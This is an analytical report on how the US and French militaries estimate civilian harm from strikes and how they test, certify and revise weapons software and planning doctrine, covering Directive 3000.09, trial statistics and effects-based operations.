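The Joint Targeting School qualifies an analyst in five days. Students must score at least 80 per cent on both a practical and a written exam, and anyone who fails either must retake the whole course. Under the 2015 rules, a qualified analyst can't make estimates for real strikes until their unit has checked that they can use its software and have made accurate estimates under supervision. Analysts who go a year without doing the work have to recertify.

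The approved software has changed several times. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) authorised two tools, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool. By 2019 the services had mandated another, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool (DCiDE), according to an Air Force document that Defense Daily quoted. The Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE) later absorbed DCiDE and automated more of the process.

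DCiDE is still on the school's list of course materials in 2026, but the one-hour lesson on automation comes after the exams and isn't required to qualify. The school therefore tests students on the rules and leaves their units responsible for their skill with the software.

The approvals also rest on better evidence for weapons effects than for where people will be. The munitions group can explode a warhead on a range and measure how far the fragments fly, and it supplements these tests with combat observations and computer models. No equivalent test can show where people in a foreign town will be at a given hour in a future war. The Joint Chiefs say that no precise way of predicting where civilians will be exists, and they warn against presenting the result as a precise "casualty count". An analyst still multiplies the weapons figures by the population figures and gives the commander a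 single number.

### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that people follow the hours in the table and that buildings still have the functions listed in the database. Both assumptions become less reliable as a war goes on and the data age. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures, which he thought gave its models a built-in bias.

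The method leaves out passers-by unless intelligence can predict their presence, as it might with rush-hour traffic or the crowd at a football match. The Joint Chiefs defend the level 4 assumption that civilians are indoors partly by arguing that nobody can predict where people outdoors will be. That explains why passers-by are hard to count, but it doesn't make them any more likely to be indoors. An estimate of zero therefore applies only to the people the method includes.

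The estimate also excludes weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, such as a hidden ammunition store catching fire. The Joint Chiefs require no formal estimate for tank guns or for most cannon and rockets fired directly from aircraft. In urgent cases, an aircrew or a controller on the ground can make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode".

An American strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 involved several of these gaps. Two snipers on the second floor of a building were firing at Iraqi troops within 65 metres of it. An aircraft dropped a guided bomb with a delayed fuse, which killed the snipers, and more than 100 civilians also died. According to the Defense Department, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted.

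Defense Daily reported from released documents that bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. Planners made no informal estimate just before the strike because the threat to the troops was immediate. The officer who approved the attack did not know about the civilians, and the investigating general concluded that the officer would have refused if he had known. John Emery, an academic critic of such estimates, called the strike negligent and said the harm was foreseeable in a dense city. A formal estimate probably would not have changed the decision, because it would have started from the same wrong belief about who was inside and left out the planted explosives.

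### Two studies and the Pentagon's reply

The obvious test of the method is to compare its estimates with the actual results of strikes. The Joint Staff's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* called for such a check in 2010, and a follow-up study, *Civilian Casualties: We Need Better Estimates—Not Just Better Numbers*, called for it again in 2018. The 2018 study found that the formal process, however rigorous, had "never been calibrated with real world data".

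Calibration here means finding out how often an estimate is right. Suppose analysts had predicted no casualties for 500 strikes, and investigators later found civilian dead at 40 of the sites:

40 ÷ 500 = 8 per cent

A commander would then know that an estimate of zero came with about a one-in-twelve chance of killing somebody. Analysts could also look for what the 40 sites had in common. Larry Lewis, who worked on both studies, told Defense Daily that there was already a pattern of strikes on buildings causing casualties that nobody had expected when the strikes were approved. According to the 2018 study, calibration could also help attackers, because the method may overestimate harm in some situations and needlessly hold back strikes.

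Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, replied that the method was a deliberate process that trained analysts carry out, not "an algorithm or computer program". This is true of the method as a whole, since analysts identify buildings, choose among techniques and decide whether to trust the table. But the casualty formula gives the same answer to everyone who enters the same figures, and the Joint Chiefs call the method "simple and repeatable". Its predictions can still be compared with results, even though people are involved in the process.

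The Defense Department also told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method using data on weapons and strikes. The 2015 edition partly supports this, since it incorporated lessons from five operations, including those in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya, and changed how analysts treat human shields and large dual-use buildings. These changes may well be improvements, but a rule can be revised many times without anyone measuring how often it is wrong.

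The department's best argument was that civilian deaths have many causes, including the enemy's actions, so statistics on the effect of a single tool are "generally not practical". Estimating how many lives DCiDE has saved would be hard. But the studies recommended comparing predicted harm with actual harm, which is easier and which Lewis insisted was practical.

It does require reliable counts of the dead. Garlasco said that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan had carried out ground investigations, but that these stopped in 2015. Lewis blamed the lack of progress on there being no dedicated money and no one in the department responsible for the work.

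### The casualty cut-off value

The cut-off in the worked example is called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, traced its origin for Defense Daily to 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were not civilians, and Omar got away. According to Gersten, Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander whose limit was six could fire without an argument if four people were in view.

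The cut-off therefore began as a way to let commanders strike, though it later also restrained them. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, but it varied with the target's importance. Gersten gave the examples of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Commanders had to ask a superior for permission to exceed the limit. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15, and said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100".

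That record may mean that Gersten asked only when the case was strong, and that the limit worked by making him think before he called. It may also mean that the referral was a formality. The number of requests that officers decided not to make would help settle the question, but Gersten did not give it.

The Defense Department removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, saying it was not "effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law required and prolonged wars, giving groups such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco also saw little value in the cut-off, because it was a limit applied to an estimate that nobody had checked.

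Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replied that without a number, commanders don't have to discuss how much harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to fewer civilian casualties. If he is right, the cut-off was useful even with poor estimates, because everyone below the commander could tell from it how much caution to use. But limits and casualties could also move together because governments set low limits in less intense campaigns.

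The law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. It has never set a number for this, and a strike below the cut-off could still fail the legal test. Removing the cut-off returned more of the decision to the commander's judgement. It also removed the clearest written trigger for sending a strike to someone more senior.

### The French version

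France uses nearly the same method but describes its authority differently. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by the French joint doctrine centre (CICDE), calls it "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". An estimate informs the commander and shows how senior a commander must be to decide on the attack, but it neither authorises nor forbids the attack.

Each of the five levels corresponds to a rank of decision-maker. The French defence staff sets the acceptable risk to civilians, for example 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and can change it for each theatre of operations. That risk stays constant from level 1 to level 4, because each step adds restrictions on the weapon to make up for the civilians being closer. At level 5 the risk is no longer constant, and under the doctrine the decision-maker is warned that the strike will cause collateral damage.

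In practice the framework limits what officers can do. An officer with authority for level 2 can't approve a strike that fails the level 2 criteria, and anyone who skips the procedure risks military or criminal penalties. The American text, meanwhile, allows some discretion. The Joint Chiefs say that the method should not be the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target, and that other considerations may outweigh its result. Both countries make the procedure compulsory and leave the final judgement to a commander. The clearest difference was the American casualty cut-off, which the French doctrine does not mention.

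The two methods also have the same limitations. CICDE says that the estimate cannot account for civilians who appear suddenly near the target. It also describes the French method as totally interoperable with the US and NATO methods, with the same vocabulary, and the French national targeting centre at Creil now teaches the American course. Allies can therefore easily check and use each other's estimates, but an ally's second estimate is unlikely to catch an error in an assumption the allies share.

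Shared methods can also diverge. The 2014 French doctrine includes a check of target size at level 2. The Americans dropped their own minimum-size check from that level in December 2015, seventeen months after the French doctrine came out.

### American policy in 2026

In 2022 the Defense Department launched a wider programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the programme called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, which would have helped with the weakest figures in the estimate. A department-wide policy followed in December 2023 (Myers, 2023, *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*).

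The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the administration also lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force and broadened the target categories. Fewer strikes would then be referred up the chain of command, regardless of how much civilian harm was estimated.

The department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence still exists but has lost most of its staff, which fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The center scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that it may not investigate major incidents such as the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Wes Bryant, its former head of harm assessments,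 said the Pentagon kept the center mostly so it could claim to be following the law. Bryant was among those forced out, so he is hardly neutral, but two serving officials confirmed the staffing figures.

Collateral damage estimation continues despite this, and the Joint Targeting School still qualifies analysts, up to 30 at a time. But the capacity to check whether their estimates are right has shrunk. To test the estimates, a calibration study would need records of past harm.

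The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Rose and Allam reported in August 2026 that criticism of the civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration of the civilian-protection programme that Hegseth had cut (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026). The following month, a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters. The United States had helped to found the effort but sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, 2026).

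## How software is tested and approved, and what approval fixes in place

A calibration study would compare approved estimates with the results of real strikes, but armed forces do most of their checking before anyone uses the software, and the approval can then last for years. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains much of the American procedure for weapons with autonomous functions.

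### From requirement to fielding

The invented rule from the earlier example labels an aircraft track hostile if the track is faster than 200 metres per second, descends at more than 30 metres per second, gives no valid IFF reply and is outside the safe corridor.

An air-defence unit asks for software that warns it of attacking aircraft in time to fire. That requirement is too vague to test, so engineers write a specification that lists the four conditions and their values. Testers then judge the software only against the specification. If a test missile flies past at 190 metres per second and the software doesn't label it, the tester records a pass, because that speed is outside the specified range.

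Testers can verify written rules thoroughly. Each of the four conditions either holds or doesn't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A tester can run all of them, along with values just above and below each threshold. This produces a record of which test covered which line of the specification.

*Operational test.* Ordinary crews use the software in conditions meant to resemble combat, against people playing the enemy. This is the main chance for validation, because a crew may discover that the specification itself is wrong. The test produces a report on how well crew and software perform together. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan for the largest programmes.

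Testers can't fire hundreds of missiles at a crew, so they also use simulations, and an authority has to accredit each simulation for that use. If a simulation's builders took their missile speeds from the same intelligence report as the rule's author, every simulated missile would fly faster than 200 metres per second. The rule would then pass because the test shared its assumption about missile speed.

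For safety approval, engineers list the ways the system could hurt the wrong people, with the severity and likelihood of each, and an official accepts the risk that remains. Under Military Standard 882E, the American safety standard, software that acts alone gets the closest analysis, and software that only informs an operator gets less. The lighter analysis is reasonable if the operator can catch the software's mistakes, but harder to defend if the operator has only eight seconds to do so.

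*Security approval.* An official accepts the remaining risk of intrusion or tampering and grants an "authority to operate".

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy. Lawyers consider the weapon's intended use, so a finding that a software rule is lawful for defending a remote airfield may not hold if the rule is used near a busy civilian air route. Commanders must still judge each attack separately.

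When a system is fielded, the service certifies that its operators have learned what it can do and the doctrine for using it. Commanders must then use the system in a way consistent with its design, testing and certification. The approval therefore covers how people use the software as well as the code.

### What a later change makes people repeat

| Step | What it produces | After a change |
|---|---|---|
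| Specification | Testable statements with values | Engineers rewrite the affected statements |
| Verification | A record of tests passed and failed | Testers rerun the affected tests and check that critical safety features still work |
| Operational test | A report on crew and system together | Testers examine any new operating state, and may have to retest the whole system if it moves between states differently |
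| Safety approval | A list of hazards and accepted risks | Engineers reassess the hazards that the change affects |
| Security approval | An authority to operate | Staff repeat the security tests, continuously in newer programmes |
| Legal review | A written opinion | Lawyers review the modification |
| Senior review, for some autonomous weapons | Approval before development and again before fielding | Officials repeat both reviews if the weapon no longer fits what they approved |

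An operating state is roughly a mode, such as Semi-Auto on Aegis. Letting the software move from Semi-Auto to Auto-Special by itself would be a major change. Lowering the speed threshold from 200 to 180 adds no mode, so testers could reasonably treat it as a minor change, even though it changes which aircraft the crew may fire on.

Because validation can lapse while the code stays the same, Directive 3000.09 also requires the services to watch for changes in the "operational environment" that call for new tests. But it does not specify how much the environment must change before new tests are required, or how soon they must follow.

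### Directive 3000.09 and its reach

The department wants tests to give "sufficient confidence" that these weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". One way to test this is to have a team play the enemy, see the results and try again. If the team finds that missiles at 190 metres per second get through, engineers can fix the rule before fielding. However, the team can try only the tactics it thinks of, and a real enemy can keep adapting after the test ends, for as long as the rule is in service.

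Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, calls these reviews "a simple checklist" drawn from existing rules. The department exempts weapons whose operators select each target, and supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. Aegis would therefore usually be exempt even in Auto-Special. Exempt systems must still pass the ordinary tests, which Horowitz considers sufficient.

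Every weapon under the directive must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department neither defines "appropriate" nor specifies who decides what is appropriate. Horowitz says the department deliberately avoided requiring a human "in the loop", since a person may exercise judgement by launching a weapon that later finds its own target. That position is coherent, but it gives testers no standard for deciding whether a weapon meets the requirement. They can measure whether an operator stopped a wrong engagement in time, but not whether the operator's judgement was "appropriate".

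The directive covers some decision-support software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that identify possible targets, point them out to operators or rank them, as long as an operator selects the targets. The recommending modes of Aegis fit that description. The directive excludes anything that is not a weapon system, so it probably doesn't cover a program that a headquarters uses to estimate civilian harm. It is less clear whether it covers AFATDS, the artillery software. The department's dictionary counts a weapon's related equipment as part of the weapon system, so AFATDS is arguably part of the same weapon system as the guns it directs.

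*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, and that the definition should also cover software that selects targets and directs force. The paper would keep the condition that the system acts "without further intervention by a human operator", so a program that makes a recommendation and waits for a person to act would still fall outside the definition, however closely people follow the recommendation.

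On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The memorandum set a 90-day deadline, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put in early September, and requires a review every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured updating the existing definitions over replacing them. The department does not appear to have published a new version since, so the January 2023 text remains the best guide to its requirements.

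### What 300 clean trials prove

Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Testers then have to check whether a system meets these thresholds, which takes more trials than one might expect.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of encounters. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

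(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent, because a system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300.

Weapons software often has to do much better than that. The four-condition rule, for example, wrongly labelled an estimated 1 friendly aircraft in 2,000 as hostile. Testers would need about 6,000 trials without an error to show that the rate was no higher. Live firings are far too expensive to repeat that many times. After ten successful firings, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent under the exact formula.

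If trial 250 fails and a programmer fixes the cause, the first 249 trials tested a different program, so strictly speaking, the count starts again. Engineers may argue that the fix was too small to affect the earlier results. They may well be right, but they are relying on their understanding of the code rather than on the statistics.

The trials also have to be independent. Rule-based software responds the same way each time it faces the same attack, so running one simulated attack 300 times amounts to a single trial. Testers have to draw encounters at random from the mix they expect in war.

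The bound applies only to that mix. Suppose all 300 test missiles flew faster than 200 metres per second, but 10 per cent of the enemy's missiles are slower, and the rule misses every slow one. Even if the rule fails on only 1 per cent of the fast missiles, the overall failure rate is:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, or about 11 per cent

If the enemy notices and makes 80 per cent of its missiles slow, the rate becomes:

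0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.802, or about 80 per cent

Another 3,000 clean trials with fast missiles would barely change either figure, but one trial with a slow missile would expose the problem. A tester who looks for unusual cases may therefore learn more than one who runs more trials of the same kind. However, hand-picked cases are not a random sample, so they don't support a bound of 3/n.

### The case for certification

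Certification has clear benefits, particularly for written rules. The approved version behaves the same way for every crew, so instructors can teach it and neighbouring units can plan around it. Testers can find a faulty combination of conditions on a range rather than in combat. The process also creates records. For example, the department requires programmes to document why an autonomous weapon doesn't need senior review. If a weapon kills the wrong people, investigators can look up who accepted the risk and on what evidence. Horowitz adds that operators may be more willing to use a weapon that has been reviewed.

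Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, argued for more certification in April 2026, asking Congress to require suppliers of military AI to meet standards before they win a contract. The standards would cover privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. Each supplier would fill in a "model card" listing the assessments performed, representative training data, known ways the system fails and appropriate uses. The group argues that brittleness and opacity come from design, and that operators can do little about them once a system is in the field.

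The group also proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive this minimum, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The exemption is hard to avoid, because a ship that waits five seconds could lose its only chance to stop a missile, but it removes the protection from the crews under the greatest time pressure.

The proposal is mainly about learned models. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers older systems such as Aegis and Patriot easier to understand, because engineers can trace how an IF-THEN rule produced an output. Tracing helps after an accident, but it didn't prevent the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. A card might be even more useful for written rules, since its author could state the assumptions exactly. For example, if a card included the line "assumes missiles fly faster than 200 metres per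 second", a commander facing slower missiles would know not to trust the label.

The timing is a weakness, because systems have usually had little or no operational testing before a contract. A card written at that stage would describe a prototype and the threats of that year. Unless someone kept it up to date, commanders might read it years later as a description of the system they have.

### How approval can preserve an old assumption

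Critics of certification point out that it makes systems harder to change. Suppose the enemy starts using slower missiles against an autonomous weapon that went through senior review. Under the directive, a modified version of the weapon needs two new reviews if the expected countermeasures have changed enough to take it outside the original approval, while an unmodified version doesn't. A programme manager who updates the rule may therefore have more paperwork than one who leaves it alone, even though the old rule is now more dangerous. The duty to monitor the environment should counter this incentive, but only if somebody acts on the findings.

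Staff can also overestimate what the rules require. According to Lawfare, some defence leaders read the original 2012 directive as a barrier to building any autonomous systems. Horowitz says such misreadings persisted after the 2023 rewrite. The directive does not limit research, prototypes or experiments, but he thinks fear of the process has held development back. If he is right, part of the delay comes from habits inside the department, and a shorter directive might not remove it.

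The directive partly addresses revision lag by requiring officials to verify, before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. For any system with AI, testers must also confirm that its autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data. Neither requirement explicitly covers a defensive system that uses only written rules and is exempt from senior review. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the ordinary testing requirements still apply.

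CSIS goes further and says that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from each engagement in which it uses autonomous systems. This argument is strongest where the approved rule is already failing, and weaker when software is first fielded, since commanders could continue with their existing methods.

### The software pathway and its gap on human oversight

Since 2020 the department has had a separate route for buying software, the Software Acquisition Pathway. A programme first plans its testing, security and support, then releases the software in repeated small updates, with automated tests and regular contact with users. Older procedures, designed around hardware, were too slow for this. The department now directs programmes that are mostly software to use the pathway.

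Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether a programme office could learn from the official guidance what to do at each planning step. They followed two invented programmes through the guidance, one for a learned model that combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person, and one for conventional software that planned fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction or assigned a responsibility, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to follow consistently, and "absent" if it contained nothing useful.

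For the targeting model, only testing was rated "explicit", and that rating depended on extra guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. Data, security and traceability, long-term management and human oversight were all rated "partial". On oversight, Lugo and Davis found many principles about accountability and the ability to override a system, but no required planning document and no review at which anyone had to check that oversight would work. An office could add both voluntarily, but it could also finish planning without deciding how an operator would recognise a bad recommendation or stop the system.

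One person did all the rating, both programmes were invented, and the analysis stopped at planning, so the study can't show how often real programmes neglect oversight. Lugo and Davis also left Directive 3000.09 off their list of principal documents. If the targeting model counted as part of a weapon system, the directive would add requirements for understandable displays and clear ways to switch functions off. The two problems are still related, because the directive requires "appropriate" judgement without defining it, and the pathway has no fixed point at which a programme must define it.

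Lugo and Davis found the guidance generally adequate for the flight planner, whose users can check a transparent calculation against known inputs. That finding is only partly reassuring for rule-based combat software, where some inputs come from an enemy who can react. An operator can confirm that the software applied the 200-metre threshold correctly without knowing that the threshold is out of date.

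### The 2026 instruction on Accelerated Mission Software

A further instruction, on "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that it encourages programmes to use AI to write and test code, and to reuse software across the department. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers remain accountable for that code and must put it through the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security.

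Each programme must also record, in a package of evidence, the AI models, versions and important datasets it used to generate or test software. This partly provides the traceability that Lugo and Davis found lacking. The department's components must set performance benchmarks for AI capabilities before deployment and continuously monitor those capabilities in use, which could help reveal when a model no longer suits the conditions in which it is used.

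The human approval in this instruction applies to changes to code. It doesn't fill the gap in the pathway, which is whether an operator can supervise a recommendation during a fight. Reviewers check the code for security holes, safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs, among other things. They could find none of these in the missile rule and approve it, because the code does exactly what the specification requires. Reuse makes this more important, because if ten programmes copy a module containing the 200-metre threshold, they each save a round of development but all rely on the same assumption about the enemy.

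### Does faster approval shorten revision lag?

Pentagon leaders want faster approvals, especially for weapons that shoot down drones. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive on these weapons in October 2026, a spokesperson for the department's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding these weapons (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

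Whether this shortens revision lag depends on where the time goes. Suppose an enemy switches to slower missiles and the force needs 32 weeks to field a new threshold:

| Stage | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Noticing the change | 6 |
| Rewriting the rule | 1 |
| Running 300 trials, at 20 a week | 15 |
| Waiting for approvals | 8 |
| Installing the update | 2 |

If officials cut the wait for approvals from eight weeks to one, the force has its new rule after 25 weeks, with the same evidence as before. If they cut the number of trials from 300 to 60 instead, it has the rule after 20 weeks, but the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent. Both would count as faster approval, but only the second weakens the evidence. Neither shortens the six weeks the force took to notice the change.

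Accepting weaker evidence can still be the right choice. If the old rule misses 30 per cent of the new missiles, a replacement that misses at most 5 per cent is better at catching them, and wartime patches are often justified this way. But the 60 trials measured only how well the rule catches missiles. Lowering the threshold to 180 metres per second can also cause friendly aircraft flying between 180 and 200 metres per second to be labelled hostile, if they meet the other three conditions. Testers need separate trials with friendly aircraft to measure that risk, and a hurried team worried about the missiles could easily skip them.

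Automated testing can ease the conflict between approving software quickly and testing it thoroughly. A computer could run the new rule on 6,000 recorded friendly flights overnight, while flying that many tests with real aircraft would take months. The recordings would predate the change in enemy missiles, so testers would still need some new flights to find out whether friendly pilots had also changed their behaviour.

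## How approved software feeds back into doctrine and training

Friendly pilots may change how they fly because of the software. Suppose an air force learns that the four-condition rule labels fast, steeply descending aircraft hostile when they are silent and off course. Its instructors can't edit the rule, so they teach pilots to return slowly. If that cuts the share of friendly aircraft flying faster than 200 metres per second from half to a tenth, the rule's error rate falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. The rule looks better than it did when officials approved it, although it is no better at recognising the enemy. It is also harder to change, because a new threshold would mean retraining the pilots.

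### Five routes from tool to doctrine

Approved software influences doctrine and training most directly through courses, which teach people to describe problems in the software's categories. Aegis crews learn to decide how far to trust the machine by choosing among four settings. Before the shootdowns of 2003, Army instructors taught Patriot crews to trust their software. The Joint Targeting School teaches students to assess civilian risk through five levels of analysis, though those levels come from a written method, not from the software.

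A tool can also affect who works in a headquarters. In 2003 Pacific Command assigned one of its staffs to rewrite operation plans around effects-based operations, a method that treats the enemy as a system. Trainers from Joint Forces Command spent two weeks teaching the process, according to a former member of that staff in Armed Forces Journal's *Live on, EBO* (2009). General James Mattis, in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, complained that such processes required ever larger staffs, though he gave no numbers. Supporters of Maven, a newer targeting system that includes learned models, say it has made staffs smaller.

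A force may come to measure success by whatever its software counts. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) mentions a European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. Software can easily count targets, but it is much harder to measure how far attacks have changed what the enemy can do. The paper stresses that analysts should use the results of attacks to check their original analysis of the enemy. A force that rewarded only the number of targets found could neglect this check. Software may not have led the general to set his goal, however, since anyone preparing for a large war would want many targets.

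Allies who fight together need compatible formats. Tollast and colleagues urge them to align their targeting policies, procedures and systems, partly to avoid striking the same target twice. France's collateral damage method already shares the American vocabulary. The political scientist Jon Lindsay found in *War Upon the Map* (2006) that countries that buy American F-16 fighters usually receive American planning software too. Planning concepts spread in the same way. By 2008 NATO had adopted the vocabulary of effects, and English and Coombs had edited *Effects-Based Approaches to Operations* (2008), a study of the subject for the Canadian defence department.

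The last route is through manuals. Jackson distinguishes technical manuals, which give instructions, from higher-level manuals, which offer guidance or help officers analyse a problem. Software should influence technical manuals most, because they have to describe the equipment as it is. The Navy's specification for combat system manuals is an example.

A tool can also prompt a new official rule. In April 1996 an Air Force passenger jet crashed in Croatia, killing the American commerce secretary, Ron Brown, and 34 others. Investigators thought the crew might have avoided the crash with the moving map in FalconView, a program that pilots had helped create. Later that year, according to Lindsay, the Air Force made FalconView compulsory on aircraft carrying distinguished visitors. That rule concerned equipment and did not change how the Air Force fights.

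Most of these examples involve planning tools or written procedures. They show that the routes exist, but not how much weapon-control software has changed doctrine through them.

### Effects-based operations

Effects-based operations is the best-documented case of feedback into doctrine and training, although it was a planning method rather than certified weapon software. The American military turned an idea about the enemy into a computer-supported procedure, spread it through training and manuals, and then tried to withdraw it.

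Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013) traces the idea to the Air Force's David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War and included a column headed "effects" in his first attack plan. He wanted to stop Iraqi forces from functioning, which didn't always require destroying them. For example, the Iraqis shut down some power stations to keep them from being bombed. Aircraft struck about 150 sets of targets on the first day, so that Iraq had no time to adjust between attacks.

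Joint Forces Command, which developed new concepts for all the services, later extended the method from air attack to whole campaigns. Gregor's *Military Planning Systems and Stability Operations* describes the underlying "system-of-systems analysis". Staff first researched the adversary's political, military, economic, social and information systems, along with its infrastructure, to find nodes, meaning people or things whose disruption would change how the system behaved. The results went into an "operational net assessment", a store of knowledge that planners used to link each desired effect to a node, an action and a resource.

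In an invented example, planners want a militia to stop shelling a town, which is the effect. The militia buys its fuel through one trader, who is the node. The action is to freeze the trader's bank account, and the resource is the finance ministry. Afterwards, a measure of performance records whether the bank froze the account, and a measure of effectiveness records whether the shelling stopped.

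For the plan to work, the bank must freeze the account, the trader must stop delivering, the militia must fail to find other fuel, and it must then stop shelling. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the plan fails more often than it works:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Planners might get figures for the first two steps from experience with banks and traders. The last two depend on what the militia decides to do about the shortage, so those figures are closer to guesses. Effects on a power grid are easier to estimate, because a pump that loses all its electricity stops regardless of what its owner wants.

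The briefing *Effects Based Operations and Operational Net Assessment* (2002) rested on the fairly modest premise that knowing more about the adversary would help a force produce the effects it wanted with less risk of unintended ones. Jeffrey Hukill, a retired Air Force officer, wrote in Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) that the promises made for net assessment grew to include near-perfect, "predictive" awareness.

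Kulick and Davis took a more careful approach in *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases*, recommending several simple models of each adversary's reasoning so that planners had to face their uncertainty. Davis had worked on a RAND war-gaming system with a million lines of code, which almost nobody outside RAND ever used in full. He had more success with models simple enough to explain on slides. In a war game in July 1990, officials spent two hours insisting that any Iraqi threat to Kuwait would be a bluff, then worked through what would happen if it wasn't. Iraq invaded a few weeks later. The model had made officials consider a possibility they had dismissed, without having to calculate how likely it was. This is one success, reported by the person who built the model, but it suggests how such models can help.

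### Mattis's order and the replies

On 14 August 2008 Mattis, by then head of Joint Forces Command, ordered the command to stop using, sponsoring or exporting effects-based operations and the two supporting analyses. The order covered the command's training, doctrine work and support for officers' education, the main routes by which the method had spread.

Mattis's main objection was that enemies have free will and adapt, and that war has too many variables for anyone to predict accurately how a government or a society will respond to an attack. He also thought the method led headquarters staffs to want more information than anyone could supply, take decisions away from commanders in the field, and issue orders in terms subordinates couldn't understand.

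Mattis still accepted that the method worked for "closed systems" such as power grids, road networks and railways, and said it had improved how staffs assessed the results of attacks. Joint doctrine kept node analysis for targeting. Mattis also admitted that the military had fast-tracked some concepts before history, experiments or operations had proved them, which is equivalent to fielding software without validating it.

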